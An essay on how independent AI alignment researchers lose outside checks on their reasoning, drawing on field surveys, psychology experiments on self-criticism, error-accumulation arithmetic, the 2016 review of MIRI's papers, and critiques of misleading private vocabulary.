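# How independent AI alignment researchers go wrong without outside checks

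## What independent alignment researchers do and which checks they lack

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems far more capable than today's. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the wider field of AI safety, covers technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. Most people who do such work are employed by a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, a university, or a non-profit institute. Independent researchers choose their own research agenda, have no employer or supervisor directing it, and usually live on grants or savings. They have more freedom than employees, but they lose most of the ordinary occasions when another person or a result shows a researcher that they are wrong.

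### Theory and experiment

Experimental alignment researchers train existing language models or alter their internal activity, then measure what the models do. Inoculation prompting, from Arb Research's catalogue, is a typical technique. Researchers worry that a model that learns one mild kind of misbehaviour in training will become more inclined to misbehave in general. To prevent this, they explicitly ask for the mild misbehaviour in the training prompts, then test the model without the request. If the model still shows the wider misbehaviour, the technique has failed, and its inventors find out within days or weeks.

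Theoretical researchers study what holds for capable AI systems in general, including ones nobody has built. The best-known branch, agent foundations, uses mathematics to study goal-directed systems. Researchers in this branch work on what it means for a system to have a goal, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and under what conditions it would accept being switched off. They produce definitions, theorems and many informal arguments. Another mathematician can identify the faulty line in a proof, but it is harder to check whether the definitions describe any real AI system, and often no test for that exists yet.

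Few institutions pay for alignment theory, so theorists have few places to apply for jobs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety work and estimates their combined staff at 604 full-time equivalents. Those classified under agent foundations or theoretical research account for 12 of the 604. The real share is higher because groups in other categories also do theory.

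### Who works independently, and how many

*Some advice on independent research* (Hobbhahn, 2022) gives several other reasons why people work independently: they are doing the research as a side project during an unrelated doctorate, there are too few posts, or they want to work part-time. In a comment under the post, the researcher Steven Byrnes added that he did not want to move to another city and few organisations hired remotely. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* uses "independent" more loosely, for researchers outside the big AI companies, many of whom have professors or managers.

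Independent alignment researchers are funded mostly by modest grants. Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, described earning about $90,000 a year this way, chiefly from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that typically answered applications within a month. The fund closed in August 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the legal complexity of unusual grants, including those to individuals, as one reason. Other funders have taken its place. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, totalling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,000 each. Many of these grants were for things other than research.

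The timing of a funder's reviews matters for the quality of the thinking such grants support. A funder reads a plan before the work begins and may not look again until the next application. Some funders are more involved, such as ILIAD, which funds foundational alignment research and also offers its grantees advice, feedback and introductions to collaborators.

Nobody knows precisely how many independent researchers there are. The recent surveys count organisations, and only a couple of entries on McAleese's list are named individuals. In spring 2026 MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors, commissioned a headcount of the whole field. The contractor who did the count mentions in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) that they were not counted anywhere themselves.

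Several dozen independent alignment researchers seems a safe minimum for 2024, and the spread of small grants since then makes a larger number likely. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese went through six months of authors on the Alignment Forum, the website where much of this work appears, and was left with about 80 people, a mixture of independents, academics and trainees. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 29% of the 72 who replied said they were doing alignment research independently. That is about 21 people from one fellowship, and fewer than half of its alumni replied.

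Many alignment researchers work independently only for a time. MATS (2026) reports that most alumni who answered a 2025 follow-up survey worked at AI safety organisations, although the respondents were mainly engaged and successful alumni. What follows mainly concerns researchers who stay independent for years.

### The checks of an ordinary month

An outside check is anything beyond the researcher's own judgement that can show a claim is wrong, such as a critic, a referee, an experiment, a proof checker or the existing literature. A doctoral student or laboratory employee can encounter five kinds of check in an ordinary month.

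| Check | Error it tends to catch | What an independent researcher keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A project that cannot answer its own question, or that has stopped being worth the time | Nothing by default; a mentor, if one agrees |
| Group meeting | A step that is obvious only to the speaker; a term that shifts its meaning halfway through | Calls with collaborators, if there are any |
| Referee | A conclusion stronger than the evidence; a missing comparison; a gap in a proof | Journals and conferences stay open; comments on a forum post are the usual substitute |
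| Failed experiment | A false prediction | Nearly all of it on small models, much less on the largest ones, and none if the theory predicts nothing |
| Colleague who knows the literature | A result that somebody already has, or an approach that somebody has already tried and dropped | The literature itself, without the person who knows where to look |

An independent researcher can in principle recover nearly everything in the table, but has to arrange it themselves. A supervisor asks how the project is going whether or not the student wants the question. Outside an institution, as Hobbhahn stresses, the researcher has to write the plan, find somebody senior to read it, look for collaborators and set the deadlines. When researchers have to request criticism, they ask about the parts they already doubt. Errors they don't suspect are caught mainly by people who would have looked at the work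 without being asked.

In Hobbhahn's sketch of a typical solo project, nobody who knows the problem well ever says whether the original idea was any good. Someone writes a proposal, and a reader with general knowledge of alignment finds it plausible. The work hits an obstacle, then a worse one. The researcher narrows the project, then narrows it again to a sub-question, and publishes an unfinished write-up when the grant runs out. Readers are kind about the effort. Hobbhahn notes that in an ordinary research job, a supervisor might have urged the researcher to drop the project sooner.

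Forum comments are a weaker check than referee reports, because a referee who rejects a paper has to give a reason, while forum readers can ignore a post. Wentworth reports that experienced alignment researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because explaining the problem is a lot of work and partly because there are too many posts to read. So a weak post tends to get no reply, and its author can't tell whether it was wrong, unclear or unread. Wentworth suggests writing to people and asking for feedback, which he says makes a reply much more likely.

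A colleague who knows the literature is also hard to replace, because a newcomer cannot easily tell that anything is missing. Jozdien, a commenter on Hobbhahn's post, recalls trying to produce something entirely original without knowing enough to tell what would be new or which parts of the problem were likely to be difficult.

Experimental work suffers least from the lack of outside checks, because anyone can download a small model and find out that a prediction about it was false. Larger experiments are harder to run independently. OpenAI points out that research requiring the most advanced models and a lot of computing power is often difficult for people outside the AI companies.

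MATS alumni put a high value on the checks that other people provide. In the 2024 survey, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. These figures show what alumni found useful, and whether isolation makes reasoning worse is a separate question with its own evidence. An institutional post doesn't guarantee mentorship or peers either. A doctoral student with an absent supervisor and no research group may have fewer checks than an independent researcher who argues with a collaborator every week.

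### A field without a paradigm

Wentworth thinks alignment is especially well suited to independent work because the field is preparadigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet agree on the basic problems, methods and standards of success. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, and Wentworth quotes Kuhn's example of optics before Newton. Some writers thought light was particles that leave an object, and others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye. They had no shared beliefs to start from, so each "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations". Each was also fairly free to choose which experiments to discuss, because they had not agreed on what a theory of light had to explain. In their books, they argued with rival schools about as much as they studied nature.

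Wentworth thinks alignment is in the same condition. Researchers lack both the answers and the right way to frame the questions, so finding better frames is a central part of the job. That is hard for people committed to an existing organisation's strategy. An outsider can bring tools from other fields, as Wentworth did from systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics, and may notice an important problem that the established groups have overlooked.

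The premise now fits some parts of the field better than others. In 2021 Wentworth described alignment as largely a problem that had not happened yet, on technology that nobody had invented. By 2025 the largest categories in McAleese's count were interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), the safety of language models, and a miscellaneous group that is mostly experimental. People in those areas share models, tools and some standards of evidence. The comparison with early optics fits the theoretical part of the field much better. That part may also be larger than it appears in the surveys, since Arb Research concedes that its catalogue mostly captures work on problems that people can already write papers about.

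Even where the premise holds, it supports freedom to choose an agenda, not freedom from criticism. In the same essay, Wentworth tells newcomers to read a lot of other people's work, learn some of the existing jargon, publish the intuitions behind their strategy and ask for feedback. New frames are valuable because the field is preparadigmatic, but that also makes them hard to check. A critic has to learn the frame before finding the mistake in it, and a busy one may reasonably decline. Referees have the same trouble, because they judge papers by shared standards and a preparadigmatic field has few. Institutional theorists in alignment are therefore less well protected from error than chemists, though a wrong line in a proof or a failed prediction is still wrong in any field.

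### Drift

Drift is a gradual loss of contact with outside checks, in which errors accumulate unnoticed and researchers build later work on them. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of an argument has an independent 5% chance of containing a mistake, and that the conclusion depends on all twenty steps. If nobody checks the argument, the chance that every step is sound is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. If colleagues catch and repair four in five mistakes, the risk per step falls to 1% and the chance that every step is sound rises to about 82%. In both cases, each step looked right to the person who wrote the argument. Real arguments seldom depend on every step, so some conclusions survive a mistake.

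Researchers who drift have lost the means of telling whether they are right, though they may be. Researchers with excellent colleagues are often wrong, but they find out from those colleagues. Slow work is also different from drift. Someone can spend four years on one theorem without publishing and still have the work checked throughout, if a competent reader goes through the lemmas as they are written.

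Drift is most easily confused with holding an unpopular view, because at first glance both look like one person disagreeing with everyone else. A dissenter who has not drifted can state the majority's objections in terms the majority would accept, and can name a result that would prove the dissenting view wrong. That person has faced the checks and still disagrees with some of the people applying them. Alignment theory is unsettled enough that many of these dissenters may turn out to be right.

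Drift leads to four errors in particular. The first is building a private framework, a connected set of concepts that only its author uses and has never translated into shared terms, so critics cannot evaluate it. The second is rediscovering a known result without realizing it is known, sometimes after months of work that a well-read colleague could have saved. The third is extending a theory for years without running a test it could fail. The fourth is adjusting a theory to answer each objection until no possible observation would count against it.

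## Does working alone make reasoning worse?

Working alone probably does make reasoning worse, mainly because more mistakes survive. Nobody has measured how large the effect is for people who spend years on one research project. The argument has three premises. The first, which psychologists have tested many times, is that people find faults in other people's reasoning more readily than in their own. The second, which is mostly arithmetic, is that a fault in one step of a long research project can spoil the steps after it. The third, for which the evidence is indirect, is that a lone researcher meets fewer objections per step than somebody with colleagues.

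### Finding faults in one's own ideas

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. When they felt highly confident, they announced what they thought the rule was. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students got it right on their first announcement.

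A typical student suspected that the numbers went up in twos, tried 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18, heard each time that the set followed the rule, and announced the guess. Those sets fit both the guess and the true rule, so no number of them could reveal the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have revealed it. The six successful students tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, and they often chose sets that broke their current guess. The students who announced a wrong rule tried fewer than four on average, and most of them never tried to break their guess.

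Hearing that they were wrong helped many of the students. Thirteen announced exactly one wrong rule, and ten of these were right at the next attempt (the other three made no further announcement). Nine more announced at least two wrong rules. A few students only reworded the rule they had just been told was wrong. One of them learned that an ascending series with regular intervals was wrong, and immediately proposed the same rule in different words, saying that the first number is arbitrary, the second is larger, and the third exceeds the second by the same amount. Wason thought that changing the description made such students believe they had changed the idea. He also pointed out that in real life no authority tells people whether their conclusions are right.

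The task makes people look worse at reasoning than they are. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) follow the psychologists Klayman and Ha in defending the students' strategy. Checking cases where you expect a "yes" works well in most situations. It fails here because the true rule is much broader than the obvious guesses. The same strategy would soon have exposed a guess that was too broad. Still, a theorist whose definition is too narrow is in the students' position, because the examples that come to mind tend to be the ones the definition covers.

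In later versions of the task, experimenters told participants to try to refute their own guesses, and fewer than one in ten managed it. When experimenters presented a guess as somebody else's, more participants tried to refute it, and they gave it up more readily.

Mercier and Sperber explain this by proposing that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, so that people could persuade others and avoid being misled themselves. If they are right, people should be biased when they produce arguments and fairer when they judge other people's. They cite results from a card puzzle called the selection task. Four cards show 4, E, 7 and K, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants have to pick the cards that would test the rule. The answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. About 10% of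 people solve it alone, but the figure reached 80% in groups.

Those groups did more than copy their best member. If each person has a 10% chance of solving the puzzle, a group of five has only about a 41% chance of including a solver. Mercier and Sperber note that groups sometimes reach the right answer even when nobody had it at the start, because different members are right about different parts. In transcripts, people change their minds only after others have convinced them. Paying people for correct answers, by contrast, does little to improve their performance on such problems.

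People recognise the right answer to the card puzzle once somebody explains it, but questions in alignment theory often have no answer that is so easy to recognise. Discussion also helps much less when everyone already agrees. Each member then adds arguments for the shared view, nobody challenges them, and the group becomes more confident.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) made a cleaner comparison by having people judge the same argument twice, once as their own and once as a stranger's. In the first experiment, 237 people answered five short logic problems online and wrote a reason for each answer. They then saw each problem again, with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their own answer. On one problem, the experimenters presented the participant's own answer and argument as the stranger's, and told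 the participant that they had originally given a different answer.

About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed. Of those who had not, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject their arguments for wrong answers (66%) than their arguments for right ones (41%).

The second experiment, with 174 people, added an opening stage in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could revise the answer. Writing the argument barely helped them correct errors. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants later saw their own arguments presented as a stranger's, those who didn't notice the trick rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of the arguments for right ones.

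These results have two weaknesses. The experimenters had to exclude everyone who noticed the trick, and those people had tended to do better on the problems. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the remaining participants may not have been paying attention. The trick also changed two things at once, since participants believed both that the argument was a stranger's and that they had taken the opposite side. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement matters, because people also accept strangers' arguments uncritically when they like the conclusion. A reader who already agrees with a researcher is therefore a weaker check than one who doubts the result.

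Critics make mistakes too. In both experiments, participants rejected more than two in five of their own good arguments when they thought they were someone else's. A researcher who accepted every objection would discard a lot of sound work.

### Scientists in laboratory meetings

Puzzles last a few minutes and mean little to the people solving them. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied working scientists instead, spending a year in molecular biology laboratories and recording their weekly meetings. More than half the experiments discussed in the meetings had produced unexpected results, according to Times Higher Education. The scientists usually suspected a fault in their method first and proposed new experiments to avoid the problem.

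In *Use of Unexpected Findings*, Baker (1994) analysed four meetings of an immunology laboratory. The scientists presenting their work spent more reasoning on unexpected findings than on expected ones, and the rest of the group also discussed the unexpected findings at length. This is some evidence against the idea that people overlook problems in their own work. But the presenters were speaking to colleagues who could have raised those findings anyway, and the study did not compare the meetings with scientists thinking about the same data alone, so we can only guess what someone working alone would have missed.

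Dunbar also thought that a group's mix of backgrounds mattered. *Why A Junto Works* quotes his observation that in the one laboratory that made no new findings during his study, the members had similar, highly specialised backgrounds and hardly ever used analogies. He concluded that such a group has no more material for analogies than a single person does. One unproductive laboratory is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the finding that discussion among people who already agree corrects few errors.

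A disciplined person can do some of a critic's work alone. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn mention an account of the physicist Michael Faraday in which he first gathered support for a new idea, then tried to disprove it. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, a reply to Mercier and Sperber, grants that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that it later came to serve other purposes. That is a fair objection to the evolutionary story, but the case against working alone rests only on the narrower finding that people are worse at criticizing ideas they believe are theirs, which leaves room for exceptions like Faraday.

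### How mistakes accumulate over many steps

In the earlier illustration of drift, each step of an unchecked twenty-step argument had a 5% risk of being wrong, so the whole argument had a 36% chance of being sound. If a critic catches half the mistakes and the author fixes them, the risk per step falls to 2.5% and the chance that the whole argument is sound rises to 60%. A second critic who catches half of the remaining mistakes raises that chance to 78%.

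This assumes that any critic is equally likely to spot any mistake. Suppose instead that half the author's mistakes come from assumptions the critic shares. The critic misses all of those and catches half of the rest, so the risk per step is 3.75% and the argument is sound 47% of the time. Adding more critics with the same training soon stops helping, because they all miss the mistakes that come from those shared assumptions.

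| Who checks the twenty steps | Risk of a surviving mistake per step | Chance that every step is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 36% |
| One critic who shares the author's blind spots | 3.75% | 47% |
| Any number of critics with those same blind spots | 2.5% at best | 60% at best |
| One critic without them | 2.5% | 60% |
| Two independent critics without them | 1.25% | 78% |

By these numbers, one outsider is as useful as an unlimited number of like-minded colleagues. An author rereading their own draft is an extreme case of a like-minded critic, and a chatbot that has absorbed the author's framing may be another.

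A critic helps more when an argument is longer. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, a critic who catches half of all mistakes raises the chance that a five-step argument is sound from 77% to 88%. For a forty-step argument, the chance rises from 13% to 36%, nearly three times as high. That is one reason to worry more about a researcher who has spent six years building on private results than about one who writes short, separate papers.

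It also matters when a critic checks the work. If each of the twenty steps builds on all the ones before it and nobody checks them, about seven on average will rest on an earlier mistake. A critic who catches half the mistakes as they occur reduces that to about four. A critic who only reads the work at the end may still stop the author from publishing a false conclusion, but by then the author will have lost months of work.

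These percentages are illustrations, because nobody knows the true error rate per step in alignment theory, and the rate varies between steps. A step of routine algebra is much safer than a guess about how future AI systems will behave. Mistakes also cluster, because one misunderstanding can produce several. With the same average error rate, clustering makes a completely sound argument more likely than 36%, but it also makes a bad one harder for its author to recognise, since the mistaken steps are consistent with each other. The percentages still show how a modest difference in checking can greatly change the results.

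### Lone inventors

Counting objections would directly test whether lone researchers meet fewer of them, but no study seems to have done this for theoretical research. The nearest large body of evidence is about inventors, and it covers how their work turned out but not how much criticism they received while doing it.

*Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming, 2010) analysed more than half a million patented inventions and judged their success by how often later patents cited them. People who invented alone were more likely than teams to produce very poor inventions and less likely to produce breakthroughs, especially if they belonged to no organisation. The finding on breakthroughs contradicts the popular view that lone inventors fail more often but also produce more of the great successes.

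Singh and Fleming suggest that collaborators help by criticizing and weeding out bad ideas before anyone patents them, and by bringing more ideas to combine. Two features of teams partly accounted for how their inventions differed from those of lone inventors. Variety in members' technical experience did more to prevent poor inventions than to produce breakthroughs, and the reverse was true of members' contacts outside the team. The effect of variety is consistent with people from different backgrounds having different blind spots.

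Lone inventors are only loosely comparable to independent alignment researchers. Singh and Fleming could not assign people to work alone, and inventors without an employer may have had less money, less training or fewer good ideas to begin with. Citations also depend partly on how many people have heard of an inventor. And an inventor can usually test whether a device works, while many alignment theorists have no similar test for a definition. Without experiments, theorists could need colleagues more than inventors do, though the patent data can't settle that.

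### The 2016 review of MIRI

Alignment theory's one unusually well-documented case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit outside mainstream academia that moved to full-time technical research in 2013. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had found MIRI's work especially hard to judge, set up a review of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to settle. The fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own.

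Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Two of its four technical advisers also read each of the four papers. The fifth item, a result called logical induction, was not yet written up, so MIRI presented it in person to one adviser and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

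Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The clear exception was the paper on self-reasoning, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Opinions on one of the other papers were very mixed. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' discussion by comparing the total output to what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over the course of 1-3 years". The advisers considered "unsupervised" important because they thought a supervised student would have got substantially more done in the same time.

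One review shows both the value and the limits of an outside check. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied on behalf of MIRI, which he then directed. Before the reviews, he had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in a paper on learning from delayed feedback incorrect. An outside reviewer then found important problems in the proof of a lemma on which the main theorem depended, and similar problems in the next lemma. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares agreed that it was "a bit lax", and one of the paper's three authors posted clarifications. The same reviewer also asked why the paper did not use a simpler standard algorithm. Soares answered that the paper included an example in which this algorithm fails.

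The reviewer found a weakness the authors had not suspected, but also raised an objection that, according to Soares, the paper already answered. An author needs to take such reviews seriously without accepting every point, which takes more skill than ignoring a review or accepting all of it.

MIRI had predicted that, even if it had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Soares gave the delayed-feedback paper an 8% chance of a "good" verdict from outside reviewers, and a paper on probabilities for logical statements a 20% chance. Those two forecasts held up well. He gave the self-reasoning paper a 10% chance, but it was the one that impressed its reviewer.

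If MIRI was right about this, the poor reviews carry little information. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made real progress and 90% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who initially thought progress was 50% likely should then lower that estimate only to about 47%. But a research group can say this about any unfavourable review, so it needs to name another check that it could fail. Open Philanthropy said it had found no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

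### Objections to the graduate-student comparison

The comparison with graduate students summarised a conversation among advisers, and nobody measured any students' output. The sample also leaned towards newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, partly because the question was what an extra employee would add. Soares had counted two of the reviewed papers as a single result. He had also listed a paper on a game theory problem that he thought had at least a 40% chance of a good verdict, but it was not among those reviewed.

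In its public response, MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were generally negative and called most of the criticism reasonable, but added that two of the criticised papers had led directly to logical induction, which it considered much more significant. One paper showed how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims while respecting the logical relations between them, and the other showed how to learn from patterns in which claims turn out true. The obvious methods for doing these things did not fit together, and logical induction came from trying to reconcile them. Someone who read either paper alone would have had trouble seeing that connection.

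A defender can also say that the comparison undervalues the work of posing a problem. A student in an established field starts with problems that others have already made precise, and a supervisor knows which methods usually work. In a new field, nobody had that knowledge to pass on. This is a reasonable objection to the 1-3 year figure, but the reviewers considered more than the difficulty of the proofs. One questioned whether the delayed-feedback paper's setting was a good abstraction of the problem it was meant to address.

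In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the roughly $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered, and cited uncertainty about its own assessment as one reason for giving anything. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a better case that the research might be extremely valuable. Since one more review could change the funder's view that much, its earlier judgement was not very secure, and its later one may not be either.

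MIRI was also a team whose researchers wrote papers together and could read each other's drafts, so the case can't show what happens to one person working alone. It is better evidence about a group with shared assumptions and few outside readers, like the like-minded critics in the table. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand it better than the other advisers did. But he had also written with MIRI researchers, so he may have shared some of their assumptions. We can't tell from the review which explanation is right.

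The most useful evidence in the case for a lone researcher is the advisers' opinion that supervision makes a large difference, and the unsuspected gap in the proof. If three co-authors missed that gap, a single author with no readers could easily miss one too. This is an inference, because the review had no lone researcher to compare with the co-authors and could not separate the effects of isolation from those of a hard problem.

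### When less communication helps

The philosopher Kevin Zollman made the best-known argument that scientists can communicate too much. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he simulated scientists who choose between an established method and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better, sees the results of some of the others, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Zollman varied who could see whose results.

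Suppose a new method works 51% of the time and the old one 50%. In about 35% of ten-trial experiments, the new method will succeed four times or fewer. If everybody sees an unlucky run early, they may all abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If scientists see only their neighbours' results, the unlucky run misleads only those nearby, and somebody elsewhere keeps testing the new method. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities took longer to agree but were more often right when they did, a result now known as the Zollman effect.

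Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran such models across a wider range of settings for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Less communication helped only in a small part of that range, where the problem was hard because there were few scientists, each experiment produced little data, and the methods differed only slightly. They concluded that reducing communication is poor general advice for real communities.

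Alignment theory might well fall in that small part of the range, because it has few people and little data, and it is hard to tell which approach is better. But the Zollman effect benefits the community as a whole. A simulated scientist with no neighbours has only their own results to go on, so nobody can correct them after an unlucky run. Zollman's scientists also keep running experiments, whereas a theorist who tests nothing adds no data for others to learn from. In the later paper *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that strong initial convictions can protect a community from premature agreement, just as limited communication can. Combining the two, as an isolated researcher with strong convictions does, is harmful because people then hold on to inferior methods for too long.

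*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, 2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and found that smaller teams produced more disruptive work. A paper counted as disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the older work in its reference list, because it seemed to have replaced that work. If they cited both, it counted as developing the older work. Solo authors were about as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, and 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption.

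This is the strongest statistical support for working in very small groups, and it fits the idea that a large group can steer its members towards safe or easily measured problems. But most solo authors of scientific papers have had colleagues, seminars or referees to check their work, so the finding is about team size more than isolation. The score also doesn't measure whether a paper is correct, and one of the errors that isolation makes more likely can even raise it. If an author unknowingly repeats an old result and leaves the original out of the reference list, later papers that cite both can still count as evidence of disruption.

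## Private frameworks and private vocabulary

Critics can only catch mistakes in arguments they understand, so private frameworks are hard to check. In a private framework, the author defines most of the terms through one another, only the author uses those terms to reach conclusions, and nobody has translated them into terms that other researchers share.

Good work can define its terms through one another, have only one user, or lack a translation into standard vocabulary. Mathematicians often do the first, as in modern geometry, where the axioms relate points and lines without defining either one. Every new idea starts with a single user, and a translation takes time to write. But if all three traits persist for years, critics have no way to begin evaluating the work.

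A new concept that other people take up is different, even if its name is odd. Inoculation prompting, the training technique described earlier, has a strange name, but anyone can explain in a few sentences what to do to a model and what result would count as failure. Logical induction was also a new term in 2016, but MIRI stated it in ordinary mathematics, so an outside machine learning researcher could judge it. A practical test for a new term is whether someone other than the author has used it to reach a new conclusion, and whether the author agrees that they used it correctly.

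### How names lead to conclusions

A private framework can start from a good observation. Suppose a researcher trains a small language model on new text and notices that some of its old behaviours disappear while others remain. The researcher calls a behaviour *loyal* if the model still shows it after 1,000 further training steps on unrelated text. This is a good definition because anyone can run the training and check whether the behaviour remains.

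Later the researcher wants to discuss what produces the loyal behaviours, and calls it the model's *core*. The researcher then defines a model as having *integrity* if its core produces most of its behaviour. Within a year the researcher is writing that a model with integrity will resist corruption, so developers should train honesty into the core before they make a model more powerful. The three definitions don't imply that such a model will resist corruption. The researcher has drawn that conclusion from the everyday meaning of the words, and it sounds right because a person of integrity does resist corruption.

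In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about the same habit among AI programmers, who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Such names are sensible in ordinary programming, where the programmer already knows how to do the task and the name tells readers what each part is for. But nobody knew how to make a program understand anything, so a programmer who used the name UNDERSTAND was assuming what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott thought such programmers misled themselves most of all. One of his examples was the programming language Conniver, whose designers used the name CONTEXTS for a feature that kept several databases. The name made it sound as if a program could easily understand a sentence in context.

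McDermott suggested calling the main loop of such a program G0034 instead, and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that G0034 did some part of understanding. Alternatively, the programmer could use a name that described the mechanism, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. Readers could then see the programmer's theory, that understanding consists of finding intersections in networks of nodes, and decide whether they believed it. McDermott had nothing against strange ideas, and opened the memo by saying that AI researchers were right to be proud of exploring them, because the field could make progress in no other way.

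### Replacing the names with symbols

McDermott's remedy also works on prose. A researcher can write out the definitions with a meaningless letter in place of each coined term, then check which conclusions still follow. In the invented example, a behaviour is X if the model still shows it after 1,000 further training steps on unrelated text. Y is whatever in the model produces its X behaviours. A model is Z if Y produces most of its behaviour.

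| Claim in the researcher's words | The same claim without the names | Does it follow from the definitions? |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal honesty survives further training | If honesty is X, the model is still honest after 1,000 steps on unrelated text | Yes |
| A model with loyal behaviours has a core | Something in the model produces its X behaviours | Yes, but the claim is almost empty |
| Strengthening the core strengthens every loyal behaviour | Strengthening whatever produces one X behaviour strengthens the others | No, because each behaviour may have a different cause |
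| A model with integrity resists corruption | A Z model stays honest when somebody trains it to lie | No, because X only concerns training on unrelated text |
| A model with integrity is safe | A Z model is safe | No, because lying can be X too |

The last three claims may be true, but the researcher has given no reason to believe them. The claim about strengthening the core raises a decent research question. Somebody could strengthen one surviving behaviour in a small model and measure whether the others last longer. The original wording made that question hard to notice because "the core" sounds like a single thing.

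Definitions can also become circular over time. Suppose a critic finds a model whose honesty survives the 1,000 steps but disappears after slightly different training. The researcher replies that this honesty was never truly loyal, because it did not come from the core. Now a behaviour is loyal if the core produces it, and the core is whatever produces loyal behaviours. The definition no longer includes the training run, which connected the terms to something measurable, so nobody can find out whether a given behaviour is loyal.

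Writing an idea in symbols lets readers check whether its conclusions follow from its definitions, but not whether the definitions describe anything important or whether the idea is already known under another name. Requiring symbols is also unfair to very early work, because a researcher may have noticed something real without yet being able to define it, and a hasty definition may leave out the interesting part. Asking for an example works better at that stage. If the researcher's first example of a "loyal" behaviour is a model that keeps inserting a rude word into its answers, readers can see that "loyal" here has nothing to do with being good.

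### Do misleading names fool experts?

In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher Alex Turner applied McDermott's complaint to the field's shared vocabulary. One of Turner's main examples is "reward". In reinforcement learning, the training software scores what a model does and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Calling the score a reward suggests that the model wants it, but the score can shape the model's behaviour without the model ever aiming at it. Turner also lists "optimal", "agent" and "optimization pressure" among many suspect terms, and estimates having wasted about 3,000 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work, because of such words.

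Several commenters thought Turner was exaggerating the harm. One agreed that the terms are suggestive but said they aren't that bad for people who have done enough technical work to think about the training process itself. Another gave the example of "expectation", which to a mathematician means a probability-weighted average and has nothing to do with anticipation. This commenter preferred to assume that people know what their words mean, and to criticise bad arguments when somebody makes them.

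Turner replied that the accusation was based on conversations as well as on the words themselves. Turner had repeatedly talked to people after noticing them use a misleading word, and found mistakes in their reasoning that matched it. Turner was particularly worried about newcomers. Nobody counted the mistakes, so the disagreement is between one experienced researcher's impression and those of several others.

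They did try a form of the symbol test on a real argument. Turner thought Ajeya Cotra's argument about the goals a trained AI system might pursue relied heavily on the word "reward". A commenter answered that the argument would stand just as well with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" in its place. They didn't reach agreement, but they had found a specific question that a reader can try to settle by rewriting the argument.

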